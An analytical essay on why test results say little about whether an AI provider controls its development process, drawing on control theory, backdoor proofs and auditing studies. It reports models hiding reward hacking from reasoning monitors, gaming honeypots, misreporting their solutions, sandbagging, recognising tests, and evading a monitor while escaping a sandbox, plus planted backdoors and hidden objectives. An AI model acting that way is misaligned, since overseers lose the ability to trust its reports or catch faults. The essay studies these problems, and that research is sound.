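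A system can be observable without being controllable, or the reverse. Friedland's textbook chapter *Controllability and Observability* gives the example of two carts joined by a spring. A motor on board can push the carts apart or pull them together, but the forces on the two carts are always equal and opposite, so a passenger who could measure both positions perfectly would still have no way to move their centre of mass. If someone outside can push a single cart but measure only its speed, they can move it anywhere on the track but can't tell where it is, because a cart that started ten metres further along would give the same readings.

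Another of Friedland's examples shows how much people can miss when they study a system only through its inputs and outputs. It has four parts, x₁ to x₄, one input, u, and one output, y:

x₁′ = −x₁ + u

x₂′ = −2x₂

x₃′ = −3x₃ + u

x₄′ = −4x₄

y = x₁ + x₂

The mark ′ means "rate of change". The input affects x₁ and x₃, and the output depends on x₁ and x₂. Anyone who varies the input and records the output will therefore learn only about x₁. This is harmless here because the other three parts fade to zero by themselves.

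But if the third equation were x₃′ = 3x₃ + u, the output would be the same as before for every input, while any disturbance to x₃ would grow exponentially. A disturbance of 0.001 would exceed 3,000 after five units of time. If x₃ were the temperature inside a sealed part of a machine, an engineer who watched only the output would not notice the overheating until the machine was damaged.

Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, proved that in any linear system, where effects add up and scale in proportion to their causes, the relation between inputs and outputs determines only the part that is both controllable and observable. He also found that when a system's equations change over time, it may be impossible to tell from its responses whether it is stable, even if it has no hidden parts. Gilbert (1963), in *Controllability and Observability in Multivariable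 Control Systems*, blamed many inaccurate stability analyses on engineers' failure to account for everything happening inside their systems.

The theorems show that good outputs don't guarantee a stable system, even when the system consists of only four simple equations. An AI company is not a linear system, and nobody can write down its state as a short list of numbers, so the theorems don't show that any provider has a dangerous hidden instability.

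Outsiders who test a chatbot are in a weaker position than the engineer in Friedland's example, who at least controls an input to the system. The outsiders' prompts go to the finished model and don't affect the process that will produce the next version, unless the provider later trains on them.

### The argument, premise by premise

The case against inferring control from tests has three premises:

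1. Tests sample the behaviour of a finished version.
2. Control concerns what would happen if the process went wrong.
3. A controlled process and an uncontrolled one can produce the same version.

If all three are true, a good test result can't establish by itself that the process is under control.

The first premise is true of nearly all tests by outsiders, but providers can test a model repeatedly during training. They can also test the process, for instance by planting a fault in the training data to see whether anyone finds it, or by timing the restoration of last month's version. Such exercises would be good evidence of control, but outsiders can't run them without the provider's help.

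Testing can also be part of control. Cancelling a launch because a model failed a test is evidence that a provider's tests can stop a bad model. A pass is less reassuring if a failure would have changed nothing. In 2025, OpenAI used its tests for problems such as hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block launches. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, it promised to treat such problems as reasons not to launch.

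The second premise matters even when the current model is good, because people who must judge whether the next version will be safe, or what the company would do if it weren't, need to know whether the improvement process is under control. A customer who needs a chatbot this month can reasonably ignore that question. A good test result doesn't answer it, just as the safety record of a ferry that has never started to sink doesn't show whether it carries lifeboats.

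For the third premise, suppose two companies run the same training code on the same data and end up with identical weights. Engineers at the first company have read and understood every line of the code, while at the second, AI agents wrote it and nobody has read it. The two models will respond to any prompt in the same way, so no test of the models could distinguish the companies.

Such a coincidence is very unlikely, and companies with good control probably do make better models on average, so a good result is some evidence of control, but often not much. Suppose a controlled process produces a version that passes the tests 95% of the time, and an uncontrolled one does so 80% of the time. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that a provider had control should raise that estimate to only 54% after one pass. These percentages are invented, and a larger gap between them would make the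 test more informative. But providers see many test results before launch and can keep adjusting a model until it passes, which helps careless companies pass too.

### Google's accidental penalty

Sometimes a measurement improves because something in the process has gone wrong. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. One kind of cheating is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly, for example by writing code that passes the grader's checks but doesn't solve the problem.

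*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also accidentally penalized writing about them in the reasoning. A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up shortcuts or by taking them without mentioning them.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while features of its solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who had only searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have thought that cheating had fallen by more than half, when it had probably increased.

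The 61% figure measures words rather than shortcuts, so it is easy to misread. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start of training and 126 at the end, in line with the 26% increase. It would have left about 11 unmentioned at the start and 46 at the end, roughly four times as many. The number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. On these assumptions, the model still mentioned most of its shortcuts but used far fewer of the words that a simple search would catch.

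Google also looked at a comparable run in which it hid the model's reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in the first run. But this compares only two runs, so the exact percentages may not apply to other models.

No user could have discovered this, because the run was small and not part of any production model. Google's staff could, but only by comparing the model's reasoning with its solutions. They analyzed an existing run, so at least some of the damage had already been done, and the public learned of it in October 2026. Google failed to keep an unintended influence out of the training, but did better at working out what had happened because it had the records and a second run for comparison.

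The case also shows why outsiders can't easily interpret a falling rate of cheating. Cotra points out that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, meant to show whether models behave as intended, but that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them. The newest models' good results could have the same explanation, or could partly reflect the models recognising when they are being tested.

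Even the provider may not have the right test when it releases a model. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, but nobody knew this at release because the benchmark for it didn't exist yet.

### Does a long record of good versions help?

The best objection to this argument is that people judge most organisations by their results. Most passengers have never read an airline's maintenance records, but they reasonably take years of safe flights as evidence that the airline maintains its aircraft. Similarly, a provider that has released one good model after another probably has some sound development practices.

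The objection is correct but incomplete. In the example above, one pass raised the estimated probability that the process is under control from 50% to 54%. Ten good versions in a row would raise it to 85% if the results were independent and the process stayed the same. But only a very long record can rule out rare failures, and a record is much weaker evidence when the process keeps changing.

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of requests. The chance that it gets through n independent tests without a failure is

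(1 − p)ⁿ

If a model passes all n tests, the highest failure rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is about 3/n when n is large. A model that passes 3,000 tests without a failure could therefore still fail about once in every 1,000 requests. If people use it ten million times a day, it could fail about 10,000 times a day.

The real number may be far lower, or zero, but 3,000 tests can't show that. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take about 30 million tests without a failure. In April 2025, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each had asked just one question a week, a failure rate of one in 1,000 would have meant 500,000 failures a week.

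The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the grader recognises failures. Three thousand coding problems don't show how a model talks to someone in distress. OpenAI could have run its launch tests millions of times on the April update without learning anything about sycophancy, because none of them measured it. Asking 300 questions ten times each provides weaker evidence than asking 3,000 different ones, and in the worst case the limit on the failure rate is closer to one in 100.

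The limit applies only to the version tested. Judging the process requires counting versions, because each release is a single example of what the process produces. By the same formula, a provider with five good versions in a row could still have a process that produces a bad one 45% of the time. After 20 good versions the limit is 14%, and reaching 5% would take 59 good versions. A provider that released a version every two months would need almost ten years.

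Few providers will use the same process for that long. The April update to GPT-4o included a new reward signal, so the success of earlier updates was a poor guide to how this one would behave. Claude also took on a much larger part of Anthropic's research and development during 2026, so earlier versions are weak evidence of how well people can supervise the process now.

The safety record of earlier versions is a better guide to a new one when the company makes few changes at a time and the new version does the same kinds of work. If the earlier versions did no harm because they weren't capable of much, their record isn't evidence that a more capable model will be safe. Limited capability was METR's main reason for rating the risk from Anthropic's models as low.

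A company's record is most useful for judging control when it includes some problems. A company that has caught bad candidates before launch and quickly reversed a bad update has shown abilities that a company with a spotless record may never have needed. The GPT-4o episode is evidence that OpenAI can reverse a bad update, but it also counts against the company's ability to predict an update's effects.

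Outsiders can use such a record only if they hear about the failures. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. The public had known about far fewer. This figure isn't a failure rate, since companies investigate many incidents that turn out to be minor and their models handle enormous numbers of requests.

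The public can also learn about some companies' failures later than others'. According to Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026), the security firm Irregular told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in late July 2026 that their models had breached systems during its tests. The companies disclosed this separately, with Google last. A customer who compared their public records in August would have thought Google's record was better than it was.

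## What can a model's tests miss?

Accurate test results can still give a wrong idea of how a provider's model will behave with customers. Tests cover a tiny part of what people might type, and a model may behave differently when a conversation looks like a test.

### How long a test would have to be

In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore worked out what an experimenter can learn about a sealed machine by pressing its buttons and watching its lights. His machines have a finite number of internal states. Each press moves the machine between states by fixed rules, and its current state determines which light is on. Moore proved that for any finite experiment on such a machine, some different machine would have given the same responses. This holds even if the experimenter has several identical copies, much as a tester can open a new chat for each question.

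Suppose a machine has one button and always shows a green light. A second machine moves from state 0 to state 10, one state per press, and shows green until it reaches state 10, when it turns red permanently. The two machines behave identically for the first nine presses. A tenth press distinguishes them, but it would not distinguish the first machine from a twelve-state machine that turns red on the eleventh press. However many times the experimenter presses the button, a machine with enough states could still turn red on the next press.

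An experimenter who knows that the machine has at most eleven states can stop if the light is still green after ten presses, because by then the machine has either shown every state or begun to repeat. Extra buttons make this much harder. With two buttons, a machine with 41 states can work like a combination lock, turning red only after one particular sequence of 40 presses out of about 1.1 trillion. Language models accept inputs of limited length, so a complete test is possible in principle, but a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can receive 10⁵⁰ different prompts of just ten tokens.

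Moore's theorem doesn't show that the odd machine is likely. Someone who has seen a thousand green lights should normally expect another, but that expectation depends on some idea of how the machine was built, and outsiders know little about how a provider built its model.

### Hidden behaviour that no efficient test can find

A dishonest maker could make the odd response practically impossible to find. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The bank tries the model on a sample of applications and finds it accurate. The researchers prove that the company could still have left a secret way to get any application approved by changing it slightly.

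The proof uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered model behaves normally unless an input carries a valid signature, so a tester who found such an input without the key would have forged a signature. Secure signatures exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography assumes that such functions exist. On that assumption, no tester with a realistic amount of computing has more than a negligible chance of finding even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. A run of tests without a failure limits how common a fault can be, but this fault is rare enough to fall below any such limit.

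This is a theorem about what a malicious trainer could do. It gives no reason to think that ordinary training produces such behaviour by accident, or that any provider has planted it. Goldwasser and colleagues made no attempt to hide the signature check, so someone with the altered model's weights might notice it, but still couldn't find an input that sets it off. They also proved a stronger result, in which the weights themselves look normal, but only for simple networks with a single hidden layer of random features, which are very different from language models.

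The danger is smaller still when an attacker has no control over the training code and can only slip mislabelled examples into the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, points out that the model must then learn the hidden rule from those examples. An investigator who has the weights and equally many labelled examples can learn the rule in the same way, so the attacker cannot teach the model a rule that is too hard for the investigator to learn. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the investigator could learn every hidden rule that worked for the attacker.

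That is reassuring for an investigator who has the weights and examples of the trigger. An outsider with black-box access has neither, and Kaneko does not say how anyone would obtain examples if the trigger's maker uses it sparingly.

### Can a model tell that it is being tested?

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is probably being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its good results won't carry over to ordinary use. This can happen even if nobody deliberately planted the behaviour.

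In 2025, researchers from Apollo Research and the training programme MATS took 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets and asked models whether each was a test or a real interaction. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports that the best models were nearly as accurate as people, particularly on transcripts of agents performing tasks. But the models overestimated how likely an interaction was to be a test, so they identified some tests correctly only because of that bias.

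The simplest way to measure whether a model is aware of being tested is to ask it, but the question may suggest the idea. The answer also doesn't show what the model recognised during the original task. Researchers therefore often have another model search the written reasoning for remarks about being tested. Such remarks could be obvious in 2025. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 told safety researchers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening," according to Fortune (2025). But the search misses any suspicion that the model doesn't write down, so it gives only a minimum estimate of the model's awareness.

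*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which two measures of evaluation awareness moved in opposite directions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested Claude Opus 4.5 and its successor, Opus 4.6. When testers asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the share of cases in which the model raised the subject unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Someone who read only the models' reasoning would have concluded that awareness had dropped by almost four fifths.

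AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The figure doesn't show that the model was convinced of this, or that it behaved any better as a result. But the thought was apparently absent in only 4% of cases, which leaves very little to compare the rest with.

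Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level in a few months. The reasoning generated by DeepSeek's V4 Pro included a remark that its scenario was probably fictional.

### Suspicion that the model doesn't write down

Written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how models reach their answers. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems in AISI's tests that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. For earlier models, the limit was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving a topic out of their reasoning when AISI told them to, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures on how often models leave topics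 out without being told to.

OpenAI acknowledges that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than its predecessors and says this wasn't intentional. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects models' thoughts to keep getting harder to monitor. A model that can solve a 40-minute problem without writing out its reasoning can presumably also notice that a prompt looks artificial without mentioning it.

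With white-box access, researchers can look in a model's internal activity for signs that it has recognised a test. To check their methods, they need to know when it actually has, which ordinary models don't reveal. Donnelly and colleagues therefore trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to signal when it recognises a test. They used about 164,000 invented documents about a company whose models add § to an answer whenever they think someone is evaluating them. They then trained the model to stop discussing evaluations in its reasoning. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the share of responses that mentioned an evaluation's purpose fell from 14% to 0.5%.

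The symbol responded strongly to what the researchers told the model about its situation. WildChat, in the last row, is a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots.

| Prompts | § with no hint | § when told it is an evaluation | § when told it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% |
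| WildChat (real conversations) | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% |

Without a hint, the model reacted mainly to the format of exam questions. It rarely flagged the safety tests, even though awareness would matter most there.

The researchers then tried three ways to predict the symbol from the model's activity before it appeared: probes, which are simple classifiers that look for a pattern in the activity; a "lens" that translates the activity into words; and a second copy of the model trained to answer questions about the activity. Across four sets of prompts, the best versions had median scores of 0.66 for probes, 0.72 for the lens and 0.63 for the second copy, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. On one set, all three were close to guessing. These were the best of many versions, so luck probably raised their scores a little.

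Donnelly and colleagues studied one model, made with one training recipe, and it still reveals its awareness with a symbol, so it is an imperfect stand-in for a model that gives no sign. But it relied on conspicuous cues, which should have made its awareness easier to detect. If these methods struggle to detect awareness in this model, a low reading on a commercial model is poor evidence that it hasn't recognised the test. Outsiders who have only the model's answers can't use these methods.

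### Does recognising a test change the result?

Telling a model that it is being tested can change how often it cheats, but the size of the effect can differ greatly between versions. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a November 2026 experiment that gave Claude models a honeypot, a task with a tempting opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line had little effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one honeypot, and peralice calls it very tentative, but the fall in Fable 5.2's cheating is large.

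*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how agents handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real work. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but describing the evaluation's purpose changed its results substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions moving them in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real work was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

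These findings are more consistent than they first appear. The line in the honeypot prompt mentioned behaviour, so it hinted at the test's purpose as well as its existence. Donnelly and colleagues also cite a study of open-weight models in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had small effects at most. An outsider therefore can't correct a safety score by subtracting a fixed amount for test awareness, since the score may be too low.

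A model may also react to who is testing it. Coding tools such as Claude Code put the user's email address into the text that the model reads, and models can recognise some authors by their writing style. In an experiment published in August 2026 with Transluce, an independent nonprofit lab, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues kept the tasks the same and varied the user's apparent identity. When the user appeared to be a recognised AI researcher or someone from certain AI organisations, models including Claude Sonnet 5 could report less confidence in their own behaviour, be less suspicious of possibly harmful requests, and reason more often.

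Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the effects were small on average and varied between models and between people. They probably don't matter much for most tests, but they matter more when the tester is a professional auditor, whom a model might well recognise. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they knew the person. Newer ones don't, according to Jacob Steinhardt, the Berkeley computer scientist who leads Transluce, so an auditor can no longer check for the effect by reading the model's reasoning.

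### Training that fits the tests

A model can also do better on tests than in ordinary use without recognising that it is being tested. If the training tasks resemble the tests, training may strengthen habits that work only on that kind of task. Providers add to this effect when they choose between candidate models by their test results. The effect can also arise without any provider intending it, because researchers publish descriptions of their tests and web pages about tests end up in pretraining data. Donnelly and colleagues cite work by Deckenbach and others suggesting that models which have learned how evaluations are designed score as safer, even when they never mention being evaluated.

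Suppose the imaginary provider's spring version cheated on 40% of all tasks, and its autumn version cheats on 10% of the tasks in a public honeypot test. The autumn version may cheat on 10% of all tasks, or it may cheat on 10% of tasks that resemble the test and still cheat on 40% of the rest. The test result is 10% in both cases, so repeating it would measure that rate more precisely but wouldn't show which is true.

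An outsider who knew the training inputs could see whether the provider had trained the model on thousands of honeypots similar to the one in the public test. If it had, the test would mostly show how the model handles tasks it has practised, and the outsider would know which other kinds of task to try. Without the training inputs, outsiders can't be confident which tasks differ from those the model practised on. A new test might also resemble the training data, so a good result wouldn't show whether the model behaves well in general or only on the kinds of task it was trained on.

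The November experiment on Fable 5.2 produced roughly the pattern that fitting a model to the tests would cause. The model almost never cheated in most of the honeypots in peralice's benchmark, and it cheated about 10% of the time overall, against about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best. But it did cheat on peralice's control, an ordinary programming task with a flawed grader. A closer look at the honeypots also showed that it had misreported which numbers its solutions used. One control task can't establish that Anthropic's training fitted the model to the tests, and peralice didn't have the training data. The results do show that a threefold drop in measured cheating may overstate how much more honest a model has become.

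### How much better tests recover

Testers can write new questions, make their tests more realistic, and examine ordinary use. New questions almost eliminate the problem of memorised answers. In the earlier example of leaked questions, they would show that the entire ten-point gain was false. They help much less when a model has learned the general style of a test, because a new honeypot still resembles the old ones.

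Realistic settings help to the extent that the model fails to recognise them. If it recognises a share r of the tasks, a tester will measure

observed cheating = r × (rate when it recognises a test) + (1 − r) × (rate when it does not)

A model might cheat on 10% of the tests it recognises and 40% of other tasks. If it recognises half the new tasks, it will cheat on 25% of them, and the tester will need about 100 tasks of each kind to tell that rate apart from 10%. If it recognises four fifths, the rate will be 16% and the tester will need about 490 of each. If it recognises 96%, the rate will be 11.2% and the tester will need about 10,300 of each. The worst case allowed by AISI's figure for Mythos 5.2 is that the model treated 96% of its tests this way, though the figure doesn't mean that it did.

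Realistic wording also matters when a model does not detect that it is being tested. AISI's RealityTest benchmark uses questions written by people to check whether chatbots say they are AI. When asked directly, the 17 text models tested did so between 8% and 92% of the time. Question phrasing explained 26–37% of the variation in answers, compared with 10–18% for the choice of model. A tester with a narrow set of machine-written questions could easily rank the models wrongly.

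Models will probably sometimes suspect a test in any setting. Even in real conversations from WildChat, the original Qwen model remarked on an evaluation's purpose in 9.5% of cases. This suspicion is understandable, since some users try to trick chatbots. Because it also arises in real conversations, any good behaviour it prompts will sometimes reach real users.

Experts disagree about how far examining ordinary use can solve the problem. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors can't trust test environments alone and need to sample the model "when it doesn't think that you're looking". Steinhardt doubts the value of having people review random interactions, because that "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen".

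Chiodo's argument is stronger for faults that are already fairly common. By the earlier formula, a random sample of 3,000 conversations will very probably include a fault that affects one in 1,000, and the model can't detect a test because the conversations come from real use. If the fault affects one conversation in a million, the chance falls to 0.3%. Steinhardt's objection is decisive for a dangerous ability that nobody has yet used, because testers can set up the rare situation before launch instead of waiting for it to happen to somebody and appear in a sample. Auditors need both methods, and sampling is most useful for checking whether the tests resemble real use.

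Whoever examines the sample also has to notice the fault. Companies increasingly use AI monitors for this because agents produce far more activity than people can read. In AISI's weakest simulated sandbox (a closed environment meant to contain an agent), 45% of the escape attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions. For earlier models the figure was below 15%. The 45% figure excludes the many runs in which the model refused to try, and comes from a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. Even so, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, their technical report on these tests, that some of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening faster than they had expected.

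Outsiders can see few examples of how people ordinarily use a model. Hsu and Arnesen could compare tests with real work because OpenAI has records of what its agents do for customers. Other researchers mostly rely on public collections such as WildChat, which may not resemble a company's current traffic, or on conversations that users choose to share.

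## How much more would weights, training data or records show?

Researchers can measure how much extra access helps by planting a behaviour in a model, giving investigators different tools, and counting how often they find it, but nobody knows in advance what there is to find in a commercial model.

### The auditing game

In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model with a hidden objective, then had four teams that didn't know the objective try to find it with different tools. The objective was to exploit the model's reward model, an AI grader that scores answers during reinforcement learning. Such graders have biases, and an answer that exploits them scores well without being better. The researchers also trained the model to conceal what it was doing. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

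*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that direct questioning never worked under realistic conditions, while sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret, could recover the objective. But four teams and one model are too few to measure how much each kind of access helps. A team may fail because of its tools or its members, and it can't repeat the test once it knows the answer.

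In a later, harder game run by AISI, the models sandbagged, meaning they deliberately did badly on tests to hide what they could do. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that investigators tried ten detection methods, including some that used the weights, and none reliably identified the sandbagging models.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can repeat the search as often as needed. They made 56 models from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. One model flatters every user, for example, and another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents describing it. They then trained all the models not to confess, using a weaker method for some and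 a stronger one for others.

The agent could always chat with the model, and in most set-ups it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the researchers counted a success if any of them was right. They ran each of 13 set-ups 16 times on every model, or 896 times in all. These are some of the results:

| What the agent had | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chat alone | Black-box | 35.5% |
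| Chat, plus a helper that made the model continue raw text | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a helper that made the model write the user's messages | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper that wrote the start of the model's answers | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The three best tools all used black-box access. Shenoy and colleagues report 44% for the best white-box tool, which is better than chat alone but well below those three.

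A white-box tool can make an investigator worse by supplying false leads. Steering models towards honesty often made them admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, spent its time on those. In a model that cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder picked out features about the format of programming competitions. This was the right clue, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and coding, so the failure was partly its own. Haiku 4.5 is a small model from October 2025, and a stronger investigator might get more out of the same tools.

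One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treat everyone else normally. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find it, but a black-box tool did. When a helper made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model generated users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

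These successes depended heavily on how the models learned their behaviour. Having the model continue raw text worked in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents, probably because it resembled their training. On models that learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, the average success rate across all set-ups was 22.2%, and no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group a commercial model with a hidden behaviour would resemble.

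An outsider testing ChatGPT would also have fewer tools than the agent did, because the raw-text and user-message tools rely on speaker markers that customers of closed models normally can't control. The 35.5% for chat alone is therefore a better guide to what customers could do, but the agent had ten guesses, and a real auditor would have to work out which, if any, was right.

Shenoy and colleagues did slightly better with access to the weights. They fine-tuned hundreds of models with known behaviours, then trained a small add-on that makes such models describe what they have learned. With this add-on, the agent succeeded 59% of the time on AuditBench. They report 53% for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for raw text, one point below the add-on's result.

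An investigator using the add-on can also find many of a model's habits and miss their cause. On a copy of the model from the 2025 auditing game, the add-on revealed 16 of 52 biased habits, compared with two that the model disclosed without it. It never revealed the objective behind all of them, which was to score well with the model's grader. It also often reports behaviours that aren't there. It described sandbagging in 33.0% of responses from AISI's sandbagging models, but also in 15.8% of responses from models that weren't sandbagging.

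### Comparing weights before and after an update

An examiner who has two versions of a model can subtract one set of weights from the other:

update = weights after training − weights before training

The result contains everything that training changed, as billions of unlabelled numbers. Chen, Lin and Shao (2026), in *Imprint Reader*, trained a model to put such updates into words. They started with Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and repeated four steps:

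1. Briefly train a copy of the model on questions and answers that all teach one fact or one habit.
2. Subtract the original weights to get the update.
3. Add the update to a second copy, the Reader, and ask it what has changed, in words that give no hint of the topic.
4. Adjust the Reader's own weights to make the correct description more likely, then remove the update.

The exercises used 8,592 facts and the same number of habits. In a quarter of the exercises, the update was zero or random noise, and the correct response was that there was nothing to report. These controls matter because earlier methods readily produced false descriptions of updates that contained no information.

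Chen and colleagues then tested the Reader on unseen updates, with 100 attempts at each. It produced at least one correct description for 16% of the habits and 2% of the facts. An auditor who didn't already know the answer would have no obvious way to pick a correct description out of the 100.

With the Reader, adding the right update still made each token of the correct description about 13% more likely, on average, than adding another update of the same type. This is evidence that a model can learn to read weight updates, but the method is far from good enough for an audit.

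Narrower methods work much better. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models to bring up a hidden topic, such as basketball, whenever a message began with a secret code. Their method, a forerunner of the Reader and of Shenoy and colleagues' add-on, scored 4.76 out of 5 at naming the topic, compared with 1.2 to 1.4 for questioning the models without the code. But the method was trained on 4,660 similar updates, and an add-on trained for this task was useless at summarising news stories that a model had learned. An auditor would therefore have to know in advance what kind of change to look for.

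Each of these updates also contained a single planted change. When a commercial provider fine-tunes an existing model, the update mixes the effects of a huge number of training examples. If the provider trains the new version from scratch, subtracting the old weights from the new ones is nearly meaningless, because a weight at a given position no longer has the same function in both models.

An examiner who could interpret the weights perfectly would still learn only what the model had learned. The same update could result from a careful decision, a mislabelled file or an intruder, and the weights might not show which. To find out, the examiner would need to look at what went into the training and who put it there.

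### Searching the training data

Lamerton and Roger compared searching a model's training data with questioning the model. They trained models to encourage extreme acts, including political violence, that would benefit a particular politician, but only when the user already held extreme views. In their tests, this worked about 70% of the time. They then tried five techniques for questioning the models. None revealed the behaviour, even when the questioner knew which situations set it off. But when the questioner knew the politician's name instead, the best technique worked in 17% of attempts on one model, and most worked less often or not at all.

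To test the data, the researchers mixed the harmful conversations with ordinary ones, took 100 at random and had an AI monitor rate how worrying each was. When one conversation in eight was harmful, the monitor gave its top rating to seven, five of them harmful. When one in 32 was harmful, it gave the top rating to three, one of them harmful. These counts are tiny, but a single harmful example would give an investigator somewhere to start.

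This search was easy partly because harmful examples were common. But Lamerton and Roger cite work by Souly and colleagues, who found that only about 250 poisoned documents in the pretraining data were enough to plant a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion weights. In a dataset of a billion documents, a random sample of 100 would have about one chance in 40,000 of including a poisoned one, so an examiner would have to scan everything.

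The second is that the harmful conversations looked harmful. Training data can look like nothing at all and still change a model.

### Preferences hidden in numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered what they called subliminal learning. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They threw out any reply containing anything but numbers, and fine-tuned a second copy of the same model, the student, on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it chose owls more often than before. A person reading the training data would have seen only lines such as "654, 823, 571".

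Their theory, as summarised by Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, rests on the two models having the same starting weights. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the teacher differs from the starting model by a small change in its weights, Δ. On any input, its output then differs from the starting model's by about JΔ, where J is a table showing how each output responds to each weight. If the student takes one small training step to bring its output closer to the teacher's, its weights change by

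step = η JᵀJΔ

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. To see whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction, multiply the step by Δ:

Δ · step = η‖JΔ‖²

This is a square times a positive number, so it can't be negative. The step therefore never moves the student away from the teacher's change, whatever the input is about, and usually moves it closer. If the student had started from different weights, its J would be different and the guarantee would no longer hold.

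Later experiments mostly fit this theory. Tang and colleagues trained many pairs of small Pythia and OLMo models and compared each student with control students, whose teachers had no preference.

| Teacher and student | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median rise in the preference in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with the same starting weights, trained on data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
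| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

Students beat every control more often than chance would explain in all four rows, so a shared starting point isn't necessary, though it makes the effect much stronger. A separate study, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), found no transfer between unrelated models. Its Qwen student, trained on numbers from a cat-loving OLMo teacher, named cats 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% before training. In practice, the risk lies mostly in closely related models.

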